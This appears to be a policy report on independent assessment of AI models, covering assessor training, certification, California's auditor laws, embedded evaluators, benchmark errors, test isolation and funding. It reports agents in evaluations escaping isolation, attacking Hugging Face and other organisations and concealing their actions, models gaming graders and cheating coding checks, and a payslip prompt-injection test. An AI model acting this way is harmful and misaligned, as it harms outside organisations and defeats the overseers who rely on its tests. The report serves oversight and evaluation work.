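The frontier team needs about as many hours as Apollo's work at OpenAI, and the bank's team needs about a sixth of that. The bank's team also does quite different work. Its statistician might give the model pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and its security tester might hide an instruction in a payslip to see whether the model follows it. People who had only tested whether frontier models help with weapons could easily miss both problems.

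Experience with one kind of AI system doesn't always transfer to another. An interviewee told Groves and colleagues that the methods for evaluating agents and those for evaluating existing generative models are "80% non-overlapping", so an assessor who was good at testing chatbots two years ago may need retraining.

The specialists also have to understand one another. For example, New York City's bias audits compare only selection rates. One interviewee pointed out that this ignores a tool's accuracy, so a tool that picked candidates at random could do well. A lawyer and a statistician would probably have noticed this problem if they had talked to each other.

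### Routes into the work

There is no standard way to become an AI assessor. Research for the UK government with the Alan Turing Institute found that British firms mostly train auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive or have little practical use. Existing certificates in privacy, cybersecurity, data science and internal audit cover some of the skills. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), an article from a technology trade association, describes people in the field as "largely piecing it together themselves".

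Assessors can hire academics part-time for their subject expertise. A virologist, for example, may not want to leave a university, and few assessors have enough work to employ one full-time. But a developer may offer five days for testing in the middle of term, so a retainer that pays the virologist to be available at short notice would suit this work better than a contract for one day a week. The contract should also settle in advance what the virologist may publish and require them to declare any research money from AI companies.

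Security testers already think like attackers and know how to report a flaw without helping criminals. They mostly need to learn statistics, because an attack on a model may work three times out of ten, whereas an attack on an ordinary software flaw usually works every time or not at all. Financial auditors know how to sample records and resist pressure from a client, but they need enough technical knowledge to see when a test result proves little. Specialists who check the statistical models banks rely on need less retraining. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees had worked with such specialists and found their methods useful well beyond finance.

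Secondments, in which an employer lends an employee to another organisation for a few months, teach things that courses can't. They work best between assessors and government institutes. Someone seconded from a developer would know how companies train models, but couldn't credibly assess their own employer, and a rival developer might not want them to see its secrets.

Whichever route people take, they probably learn most from doing assessments under supervision. A trainee could first repeat a finished assessment without seeing the result, then look for faults that a colleague has planted in a model, then take a small part in a live case. Supervising trainees takes experienced assessors' time. If ten of them each spend one day a week with a trainee, the field loses the work of two full-time assessors that year and gains up to ten new ones afterwards.

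An assessment firm may not keep the people it trains. British assurance firms, especially small ones, told the government that they struggle to attract and retain people with the right skills. METR's top advertised salary of $503,000 is about the cost of an AAL-1 audit. AI companies want many of the same engineers and can also offer shares. Small assessors can't compete on pay, so they do better to hire from universities, security firms and accountancy, and to borrow scarce machine-learning engineers for the weeks they need them.

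### Certifying people, processes or firms

A buyer who can't judge an assessor's skills might rely on a certificate instead. The UK government's roadmap compares three things a certificate could cover.

| What gets the certificate | What a buyer would learn | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| People | The assessor has the right knowledge and has agreed to a code of conduct | It depends on good courses and an agreed list of skills |
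| Processes, such as a method for testing bias | The assessor uses a consistent, recognised method | Methods are still changing, and many jobs combine several in a bespoke way |
| Firms | An official body has found the firm competent and impartial | Few suitable standards exist, and firms sell very different services |

The government chose to begin with people, mainly because it thought the market was too immature for the other two. A certified process can also go out of date while its certificate remains valid. Certification under the Common Criteria, an international cybersecurity scheme, takes an average of six months to a year, and many firms have decided against it because of the cost. A method for testing AI agents could be obsolete by the time it was certified.

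Certifying individuals first has a weakness that the roadmap doesn't resolve. If competence belongs to teams, one member's certificate is little evidence of the others' competence. It also doesn't show whether the employer gave that person enough time or good tools, and the government cites a World Privacy Forum finding that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. Individual certificates are probably still the best place to start, because people can take them to new jobs and newcomers can study for them. But buyers will eventually need evidence about firms too.

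The government also did not propose a regulated profession like medicine or law, which it said might be premature. Instead, it planned a consortium to do the preparatory work. The consortium launched in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, and is chaired by BCS, the professional body for IT. According to techUK, which leads its industry advisory group, the consortium should use its first year to write a voluntary code of ethics, set out the skills that each kind of assurance role needs, and map the information that assessors need from clients. A certificate would come later, probably for AI auditors first.

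The first year ends in mid-2027, so a firm hiring now can't wait for the finished list of skills. BCS had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals and offers its own certificate in ethical AI. It therefore brings experience to the role of chair, but it could also gain from a new certificate. The consortium would be more convincing if a different organisation ran the exams.

### Is it too early for a profession?

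Groves and colleagues want AI assurance to become a profession, but their own interviews supply much of the case for waiting. The interviewees all agreed that assurance should establish whether an AI system deserves trust, but their answers about what assessors should do varied so much that the researchers found no coherent set of activities. Some wanted to reserve "audit" for a check with strict rules about independence and standards, while others used it as a convenient word to use with clients.

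Assessors are hard to examine when nobody has agreed on the methods they should use. An exam might entrench current practices, and assessors who passed it might keep using them after the models had changed. Interviewees also disagreed about who should set the standards, and several suggested their own organisations. A professional title could then mostly protect the interests of whoever wrote the first syllabus. The public may also overestimate what the title guarantees. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools already had to be certified before sale.

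One argument for certifying assessors now is that people are already selling assessments. Waiting ten years for settled standards won't help customers who can't tell good assessments from bad ones. Groves and colleagues argue that gaps in the evidence shouldn't delay the work, as long as someone keeps revising the requirements. They recommend certificates with separate tracks, so that specialists in bank lending and specialists in frontier models don't have to pass the same exam. Some interviewees thought that even imperfect standards would create momentum. Others feared that poor ones would turn assessments into a formality and discredit the profession.

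A certificate could now cover basic statistics and the rules on declaring conflicts of interest, keeping records and reporting what a test couldn't show, because these are unlikely to change much. Methods for testing frontier agents are likely to change more, so a lifelong certificate in them would be a mistake, but one that lapsed after a year or two and required a new practical test for renewal might be useful.

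### California's compulsory register

California has moved faster than Britain. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813, which a law firm's article on Mondaq describes as the first American rules on who may audit AI.

Under AB 1405, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The definition probably covers an audit of whether a large developer follows its published safety framework, because California law requires the developer to follow it, but probably not a test of whether a model can hack a server.

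Registering is easy and requires no exam. The auditor pays an annual fee and gives the agency its contact details, the laws it audits against, any certificates it holds, and a description of its services in up to 500 words. It must also submit its standard procedure, including the standards it applies and its grounds for any claim that its methods are accurate. The register must carry a prominent notice that the state doesn't endorse anyone on it.

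The rules for audits are stricter. An audit team must collectively have the skills the audit needs, which fits the evidence about teams better than a personal certificate does. Auditors can't check their own work. They can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. They must state in the report what they didn't assess and where access or evidence was missing, so a client that offered too little access would see this in writing. They must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond or fix the problem.

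An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law only forbids them to seek or accept one during the audit. A long ban might deter good engineers from becoming assessors, but without one, an assessor who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to be lenient.

CalMatters' text shows that licensed accountants count as meeting the law's rules on independence and competence if they follow their profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, the state's accountancy board investigates. Accountants have well-developed rules on independence, and their code requires competence, but an accountancy licence is not evidence that someone can test an AI model. The board may also know no more about testing AI models than the accountants do.

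California's AB 1405 provides for a register of auditors but doesn't require any company to buy an audit. According to a California Senate analysis of the 2025 version, the state wanted a way to identify reliable auditors in case a later law made audits compulsory. Industry associations including TechCA opposed the bill. Preparing the register before requiring audits seems sensible, since New York required bias audits without properly defining who could do them.

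### California's voluntary credential

SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier. An auditor can ask the agency to designate it an independent verification organization (IVO), which means it has shown expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing ways to measure them. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must give evidence of its qualifications and describe the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. When the agency writes its criteria, it must consider whether applicants have enough technical experts and are independent of the companies they assess. It must also set procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for example after false statements, conflicts of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on any change in funding relevant to its independence.

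No developer has to hire an IVO. The original bill offered a defence against some lawsuits, but the final law says only that an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. The article on Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though it says the meaning is unclear. If a thorough audit found a problem and the developer ignored it, the audit could presumably count against the developer.

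The legislature also dropped a plan, described in an analysis for the California Assembly, for a new state commission to write minimum standards for audits and more demanding ones for safety. The final law instead requires the agency to look at existing standards and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Few standards exist for testing frontier models, so the agency may judge applicants largely by the methods they propose.

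On 18 September, nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought some of the dates forward. Under the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the agency must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028. It must open the auditor register by 1 December 2027, 13 months earlier than the law requires. The order doesn't change the start of the ban on unregistered audits, so auditors can register more than a year before they have to.

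The order could also make the voluntary tier much more important. It asked the agency for recommendations by 16 November on several possible changes to the law. One would require every large frontier developer to have IVOs on site for regular audits, and another would have IVOs verify developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments. *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) lists four advisers, including Gillian Hadfield, a professor who works on AI alignment, and Rob Reich, a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. If California adopted these changes, only assessors with the credential could do some of the most sensitive work in the field, and criteria that are good enough for an optional credential may be too loose for that work.

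### Accrediting and inspecting frontier auditors

Buyers can use a register to learn that an assessor exists and has made certain promises. Someone still has to test the assessor before it starts and check its audits afterwards to find out whether it does good work. American accounting is a model for the public supervision that Brundage and colleagues want. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after the collapse of Enron. Firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets must register with the board. Its inspectors read a sample of each firm's files to see whether the evidence supports the conclusions, and the board can fine a firm or bar it from this work.

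An accreditation programme for frontier auditors could begin with a practical test in which each applicant examines 20 models, some normal and some with planted faults like those in AuditBench. Without the normal models, an applicant could pass by reporting a fault every time. If the pass mark were 16, someone who tossed a coin for each model would pass only about 0.6% of the time. With ten models and a pass mark of eight, the figure would be about 5%, which is too high. Applicants should also have to describe each fault, since a correct guess isn't much use to a developer. Accreditation would cover only the kind of work a firm had shown it could do, so a firm that did well on cyber tests wouldn't be accredited to review a company's governance.

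After that, inspectors could choose a few finished assessments each year, read the raw records and rerun some tests. If an inspection takes a tenth of the original hours, checking a job the size of Apollo's at OpenAI would take about 420 hours, or ten to eleven weeks for one person. The assessor's contract with the developer would have to let inspectors see the confidential material, which developers may resist.

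Finding inspectors would be harder. They need the same skills as the assessors, who number only a few hundred worldwide, and many would have worked for the firms they inspect. The field's small size also makes punishment awkward. If only five organisations can assess frontier models, suspending one removes a fifth of them and may leave developers with nobody to hire. An inspection body should therefore have milder penalties, such as publishing its criticisms or requiring a second assessor on the next job.

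### How to recognise bad certification

A certificate is suspect if almost everyone gets it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a company could meet some criteria in ISO/IEC 42001 by doing either very little or an enormous amount. A buyer can't tell from a certificate based on such criteria which company was more careful.

Assessors who never find anything are suspect too. If one client in five has a serious problem and a reasonably good assessor finds it half the time, that assessor has only about a 1.5% chance of finding nothing in 40 audits. Clients often fix problems before the final report, which could explain a clean record, so an official should ask to see the first drafts. If those are clean as well, the assessor is probably not looking hard enough.

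Exams can fail in the same way. A question that asks for the definition of red-teaming tests only vocabulary. A better question would give the candidate 200 records from a test in which a model appeared to refuse every harmful task. The test software would have broken, so that the model never received most of the tasks, and the candidate should conclude that the test shows very little. A candidate who had memorised every definition might still report that the model was safe.

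BABL AI and ForHumanity both train auditors and certify them under their own programmes. This may be unavoidable in a new field, and it doesn't make their certificates bad, but any organisation that sells both the course and the certificate has a reason to let most students pass. A regulator could check a certificate's value by giving a practical test to 50 people who hold it and 50 with similar experience who don't. If the two groups do equally well, employers shouldn't pay extra for the certificate and the law shouldn't require it.

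## Giving assessors access, sound tests and secure environments

A qualified team can still misjudge a model if it sees only the model's final answers, or if its test marks correct answers as mistakes. The assessment itself can also do harm if the model can reach the internet.

### What each kind of access can answer

Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a model cheats on coding tasks, for instance by making a faulty program pass its checks without fixing the fault. What the assessor can find out depends on what the developer provides.

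| Access | What the assessor can learn about cheating | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use of the public product | Whether the released model cheats on the assessor's own tasks | Why it cheated, and what the filters blocked |
| Fuller outputs: versions without filters, and the raw reasoning | Whether the model planned to cheat or suspected a test | Whether training caused the habit |
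| Training records: earlier versions, training tasks and monitoring logs | When the cheating began and whether training rewarded it | Anything missing from the records |
| Weights | Whether cheating shows up in the model's internal workings, and how easily fine-tuning makes it worse | What the company knew |
| Documents and staff | Whether anyone noticed, and who decided to release the model anyway | Whatever nobody wrote down or will admit |

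These kinds of access can't be strictly ranked from least to most. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the weights but no training records and nobody to interview. METR had nearly the opposite kind of access when it studied the pace of work at Anthropic. KSL reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR relied on internal data and interviews because tests of released models couldn't have shown how much of the speed-up came from AI.

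For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, METR used existing internal material, written answers and interviews. Existing documents are usually the best evidence because they weren't written for an outside reviewer. Written answers are easier for a company to polish. Interviews allow follow-up questions, but they work only if employees feel free to speak.

Assessors also need access early enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model, just before release, could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but it is right about the timing. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside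 evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. That is too little time to read months of training records, even if the contract allows it.

Even very good access leaves some questions open. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about it.

### Assessors inside the company

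On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer's offices or systems. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, quickly promised the same, and Boise State Public Radio quotes his phrase "employee-like access".

Anthropic has come closer to this. Its first partner was Accenture, which has other business with the company, but METR has the deepest access so far. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, privileged legal information or the models' architecture (their basic design). Not seeing the architecture could matter if a new design did more of its reasoning in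 a form that people can't read.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material. METR is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Assessors in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish, while those in the middle see more and don't need approval. SecureBio is starting in the lowest tier with a review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August risk report.

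Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. By that standard, OpenAI's four agreements of 16 November are much more modest.

| Assessor | What it can examine at OpenAI | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | It can publish what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
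| METR | Versions, transcripts and monitoring records from the largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests and safety case documents | It can't publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

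Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that the access it describes is not comparable to an employee's. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce cannot publish results about internal models, which removes much of the benefit of embedding, since outsiders can already test released models. But the full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people with authority over the company will see them.

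The rules on talking to employees are also a problem. If someone who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the two have a substantive conversation. An employee who is worried about a manager's decision may well prefer to say nothing. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they don't meet Altman's pledge, and the terms bear this out. OpenAI calls them a first phase, and Transluce intends to do a more complete assessment in early 2027. It's too early to judge the results, because Apollo's four months will run until about March.

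Apollo Research obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Every assessor should ask for this right. It need not reveal any of the developer's secrets, and it lets readers judge how much a clean finding is worth. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that embedding may not achieve much if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions. After each report, an official could ask the developer which decision it changed.

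### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to third-party safety organisations. He denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

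OpenAI rejects this account. It says that all three broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reports that OpenAI also claims the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. The public statements don't settle who is right.

Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. That hasn't happened, since METR was one of the four assessors in November. It is harder to check his claim on X, reported by CNBC, that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. Such fear would harm assessments even if OpenAI had good reason to dismiss all three, because employees who don't know what they are allowed to say will say much less than they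 could.

A developer could reduce the problem by listing in writing what staff may tell assessors, promising not to punish anyone who follows the list, and letting assessors interview staff without a manager present. METR proposed private interviews in October. OpenAI says it agrees with the recommendations in the three employees' open letter, which include an open dialogue between its safety researchers and outside ones. Giving staff a clear rule on what they may tell assessors would be a good way for OpenAI to show that agreement.

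### Legal protection for uninvited testers

Some people test models without an agreement with the developer. Their tests may require them to try to get past the company's safeguards, which its terms of use may forbid. A safe harbour is a promise, in law or company policy, that people who test in good faith and follow certain rules won't lose their accounts or be sued.

Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop at which many speakers wanted this protection for AI evaluators. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing law deals with security testing of software but needs to explicitly cover tests for problems such as bias and harmful output. Nicholas Carlini, a Google DeepMind researcher, said that when he found a flaw in a model, it wasn't clear whom to tell, because the same flaw could affect every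 company that had built a product on that model.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend such protection, but want it to be targeted and to leave no gap in liability. A developer can promise not to sue over tests of its own model, but it can't waive the rights of a hospital whose network a tester's agent has broken into. A reasonable safe harbour would therefore require testers to stay within named systems, report serious flaws privately first, and remain liable for damage to anyone else.

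This would protect people who have ordinary access, but it wouldn't give them more access. Someone who needs training records would still have to negotiate with the developer.

### Tests that wear out or contain errors

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. If a model passes three of those five, its true success rate on such long tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The test still works for weaker models, but it can't reliably rank the strongest ones, which officials most need to know about.

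Other tests contain mistakes. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. It examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82, had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16% of the benchmark, and the audit didn't cover the other 362 problems. In June, the research group Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath, its set of difficult mathematics problems, after correcting errors in 42% of them.

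Many experts have used and examined these two benchmarks. A private test that one small assessor wrote in a hurry may well have more errors, because fewer people have checked it.

Assessors can efficiently find test cases that are too strict by looking at problems that strong models fail. This won't reveal cases that accept wrong answers, because those look like successes, so assessors should also read a sample of the passes. Overly strict cases are particularly harmful in tests of dangerous abilities, because a model will look safer than it is if the grading software rejects a working cyberattack.

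All this creates a lot of maintenance work. Suppose an assessor wants 50 very long tasks instead of five. If each of the 45 new tasks takes a skilled person 20 hours, and two people attempt each one to measure how long it takes, that is 1,800 hours, or about a year's work for one person. Someone also has to invent the tasks and write the scoring software. Reviewing an existing test takes less work, but two experts who each spend an hour on every problem in a set of 500 will still need 1,000 hours between them.

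After correcting a test, the assessor has to rerun older models, because their scores on the faulty version are no longer comparable. Some questions will also have leaked into training data and need replacing. A funder who pays only for new tests will end up with a growing stock of unreliable ones. Funders would do better to set aside part of every grant for repairs and require the assessor to publish the date of the last check and the errors it found.

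### Whether results predict behaviour elsewhere

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that even when a test has no errors, it's very difficult to make sure the results mean much outside its specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, thinks nobody has worked out how to effectively evaluate even the simplest form of AI. She also thinks results become less accurate as evaluations move from one model to a whole system, and then to several agents working together, because each step adds sources of variation.

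Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI gives another reason for caution. During reinforcement learning, models could increasingly favour what the grader preferred over what the user or OpenAI's leadership had asked for. Such a model might do well on any test whose scoring it can guess, then behave differently when it isn't being scored.

Evaluations still have value despite these doubts. Mallen believes there is fairly strong evidence that when current models game a task, they aren't pursuing some long-term goal beyond it. Conrad Stosz of Transluce considers evaluation results some of the industry's best evidence on safety.

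Assessors could find out how far to trust their own tests by writing down predictions before a release and checking them afterwards. For example, they might predict that an agent will exceed its permissions in one of every 2,000 sessions, then compare this with the developer's monitoring records three months later. If the real rate is ten times higher, readers will have reason to be more sceptical of the next result. Assessors would need access to monitoring records after release, which a contract for a two-week test is unlikely to include.

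### When a test reaches real organisations

Several tests in 2026 harmed people who had no part in them. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated were exchanging messages, and METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

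At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during evaluations that dated back to April. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that the models reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be offline. An outside tester ran some of these environments. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

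In both companies' cases, people believed the environment was sealed. Someone who didn't build it should therefore check before each test that nothing can get out, and repeat the check after any change to the settings. The targets and passwords in the test should be invented, so they are useless anywhere else.

Someone with the authority to stop the test also has to watch it while it runs, including at night. A week's delay in recognising an attack is too long when the agents can do so much damage in three days. The records should be kept where the model can't alter them, since KJZZ reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they had done. Investigators will need those records too. METR is looking into Anthropic's incidents, and its proposed method includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training that might have encouraged the behaviour.

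When an outside tester runs the environment, the contract should state who checks the isolation, who watches the test, and who warns an organisation if a model reaches its systems. Otherwise, the developer and the tester may each assume the other is doing these jobs.

Tighter isolation makes some tests less realistic. A model that can't use the internet may fail at an attack that it could carry out with access, so the assessor should treat the failure as weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. For the most capable models, isolation is usually still worth it, because testing them with less of it would put people at risk who hadn't agreed to take part.

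Attackers also target assessors. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but a theft from an assessor that held an unreleased model's weights would be far more serious. A developer can reasonably refuse to hand over weights until an assessor's security is good enough, but it should then offer to let the assessor examine them on the developer's premises.

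A single failure can also stop other assessors from working. By the end of August, Anthropic had halted external cyber evaluations. This was a sensible precaution, but it presumably also stopped testers whose environments had worked properly. Those testers still had to pay their staff, and Anthropic had fewer outside checks on its models' hacking abilities just after a serious failure. Developers could shorten such pauses by approving each environment separately and agreeing in advance what evidence would allow testing to resume.

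### What assessors can share

A secure environment is expensive for an organisation of 20 people, so it makes little sense for each assessor to build its own. Assessors can already share software for running tests, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. They could also share a secure building with isolated computers and staff who watch tests overnight, each booking it for a few weeks at a time.

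Computing is well suited to sharing because assessors need a lot of it for short periods. Suppose five assessors each need 100 AI chips for ten weeks a year. If each buys its own, they will need 500 chips in total, each idle about four-fifths of the time. If they take turns, 100 chips are just enough. In practice, several will want the chips in the two weeks before a major release, so a shared pool needs to be somewhat larger. Assessors could also share reports of faults in their test environments so that others can avoid them.

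No developer should own the shared building or its computers, because a company that runs an assessor's computers may be able to see what the assessor is testing before the report is finished. OpenAI is providing the devices and computing for Transluce's pilot, which is practical because the pilot lasts only six weeks and takes place on OpenAI's premises.

Assessors should keep their private test questions separate, because one leak could otherwise spoil everyone's tests. They also need to keep each developer's secrets separate, so that a team working with Anthropic can't read what OpenAI has shown another team in the same building. And they should choose their own methods and reach their own conclusions, because agreement between two assessors adds little evidence if they use the same questions and the same judge model.

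Having every assessor depend on one secure facility is also risky, because a fault there could halt outside testing of every developer's models. Two facilities with different designs and operators would cost more, but testing could continue in one while engineers repaired the other.

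## Paying assessors while keeping them independent

A developer usually chooses its own assessor, decides what that assessor may see, and often pays for the assessment. An assessor that publishes a harsh report therefore risks losing its next contract. If its work depends on unreleased models, it may also lose access to them.

The best-known example of this problem comes from accounting. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions of dollars from it in consulting fees. When signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them to avoid upsetting a valuable client. No bribe was needed, because Andersen already knew what income it could lose. Enron collapsed, and thousands of people lost jobs and pensions. Research on financial auditing also finds that such incentives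 bias findings in management's favour even when there is no fraud.

Some evidence suggests that AI assessors face the same pressure. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that developers will keep working with them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind California's auditor register, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Neither identified a finding that an assessor had softened, so their accounts are evidence of the pressure but not of its effects.

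Saurous's remark is telling because METR takes only free tokens from AI companies, not money. But those tokens can be worth a lot. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 in tokens, on credits that OpenAI paid for. The three investigators' 140 hours at OpenAI would have cost only about $34,000, even at METR's top advertised salary, so OpenAI covered most of the cost of an investigation into itself.

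Finding someone else to pay assessors would solve only part of the problem, because the developer would still control access.

### Six ways to pay

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* that assessors need a viable business model and asks who will pay them. There are at least six possible answers, and the table shows how each would typically work.

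| Model | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | Who can end the work | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, and anyone else the contract allows |
| Philanthropy | Donors | The assessor chooses its subjects, but the developer decides whether to let it in | The donor or the developer | The developer, and the public as far as the access agreement allows |
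| Pooled industry fund | Several developers together | The fund | The fund, or a developer that refuses access | Whoever the fund's rules name |
| Insurer pays | The insurer, which recovers the cost through premiums | The insurer | The insurer, or a developer that changes insurer | The insurer and usually the developer |
| Levy with state assignment | Developers, through a compulsory charge | A state agency | The agency | The agency in full, and the public in part |
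| Government institute | Taxpayers | The government | The government, or the developer if access is voluntary | The government, which may keep it secret |

Payment by the developer is the easiest funding to arrange and grows with the number of models, but it gives the developer the most influence. Philanthropic funding means assessors don't have to charge the developer. Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable to support a large field, though one well-known organisation, METR, has done well on it.

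Brundage and colleagues think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention as payers, because both have more use for an accurate finding than for a satisfied client. The insurer's role has an old precedent in the first of the TÜV inspection bodies, which began as an association that both inspected and insured boilers. More than 20 businessmen founded it after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865. But insurers can't learn to price AI catastrophes from many separate incidents, as they can with boiler explosions.

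Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any payment model yet, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. The best evidence probably comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other people to recheck some of the readings.

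Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the particulate limit, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

This is encouraging for both the pooled fund and the levy, but the researchers changed several things at once, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the payment. The rechecks may have mattered just as much. A second technician can measure the same chimney again, but rechecks are harder to do for AI because two competent assessors may honestly disagree about whether a developer's safety argument is sound.

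### How much one client matters

Suppose an assessor has 30 staff who each cost $200,000 a year, so it needs $6 million a year. Five developers hire it directly, and the largest pays $2.7 million, or 45% of the assessor's income. If that client leaves, the assessor will have to cut 13 or 14 jobs. Even if a critical report raises the chance of this by only ten percentage points, the expected loss is $270,000, more than the annual cost of one employee.

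Now suppose the same five developers pay $60 million into a fund that supports ten assessors of this size. The largest developer still contributes 45%.

| | Developers pay directly | Pooled fund |
|---|---|---|
| Money that originates with the largest developer | 45% | 45% |
| Loss if that developer rejects only this assessor | $2.7 million | Nothing, if the fund gives the assessor other work |
| Loss if that developer stops paying altogether | $2.7 million | $2.7 million, if the fund cuts every assessor equally |
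| Share of income controlled by the most important payer | 45%, by the developer | 100%, by the fund |

The fund makes it much harder for the largest developer to punish a single assessor, although it doesn't make the assessor less dependent on that developer's money. To punish one, the developer would have to withdraw $27 million from all ten, which people would notice. A law making contributions compulsory would prevent even that.

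However, the assessor now depends entirely on the fund. If the largest contributor controls the fund's board, the assessor could be worse off than when it had five separate clients. Designers of such a fund should therefore consider who governs it at least as carefully as who contributes.

### The pooled-fund plan

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. In July 2025 they estimated this at about $10 million to $50 million per company, which they compare with what large American companies pay for financial audits. Five contributions of $30 million would total $150 million a year, about twice the recent commitments to METR.

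The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. An independent non-profit would run the new fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, who would need a record of red-teaming and good internal security to qualify. It would also keep a list of approved methods and update it as the technology changed.

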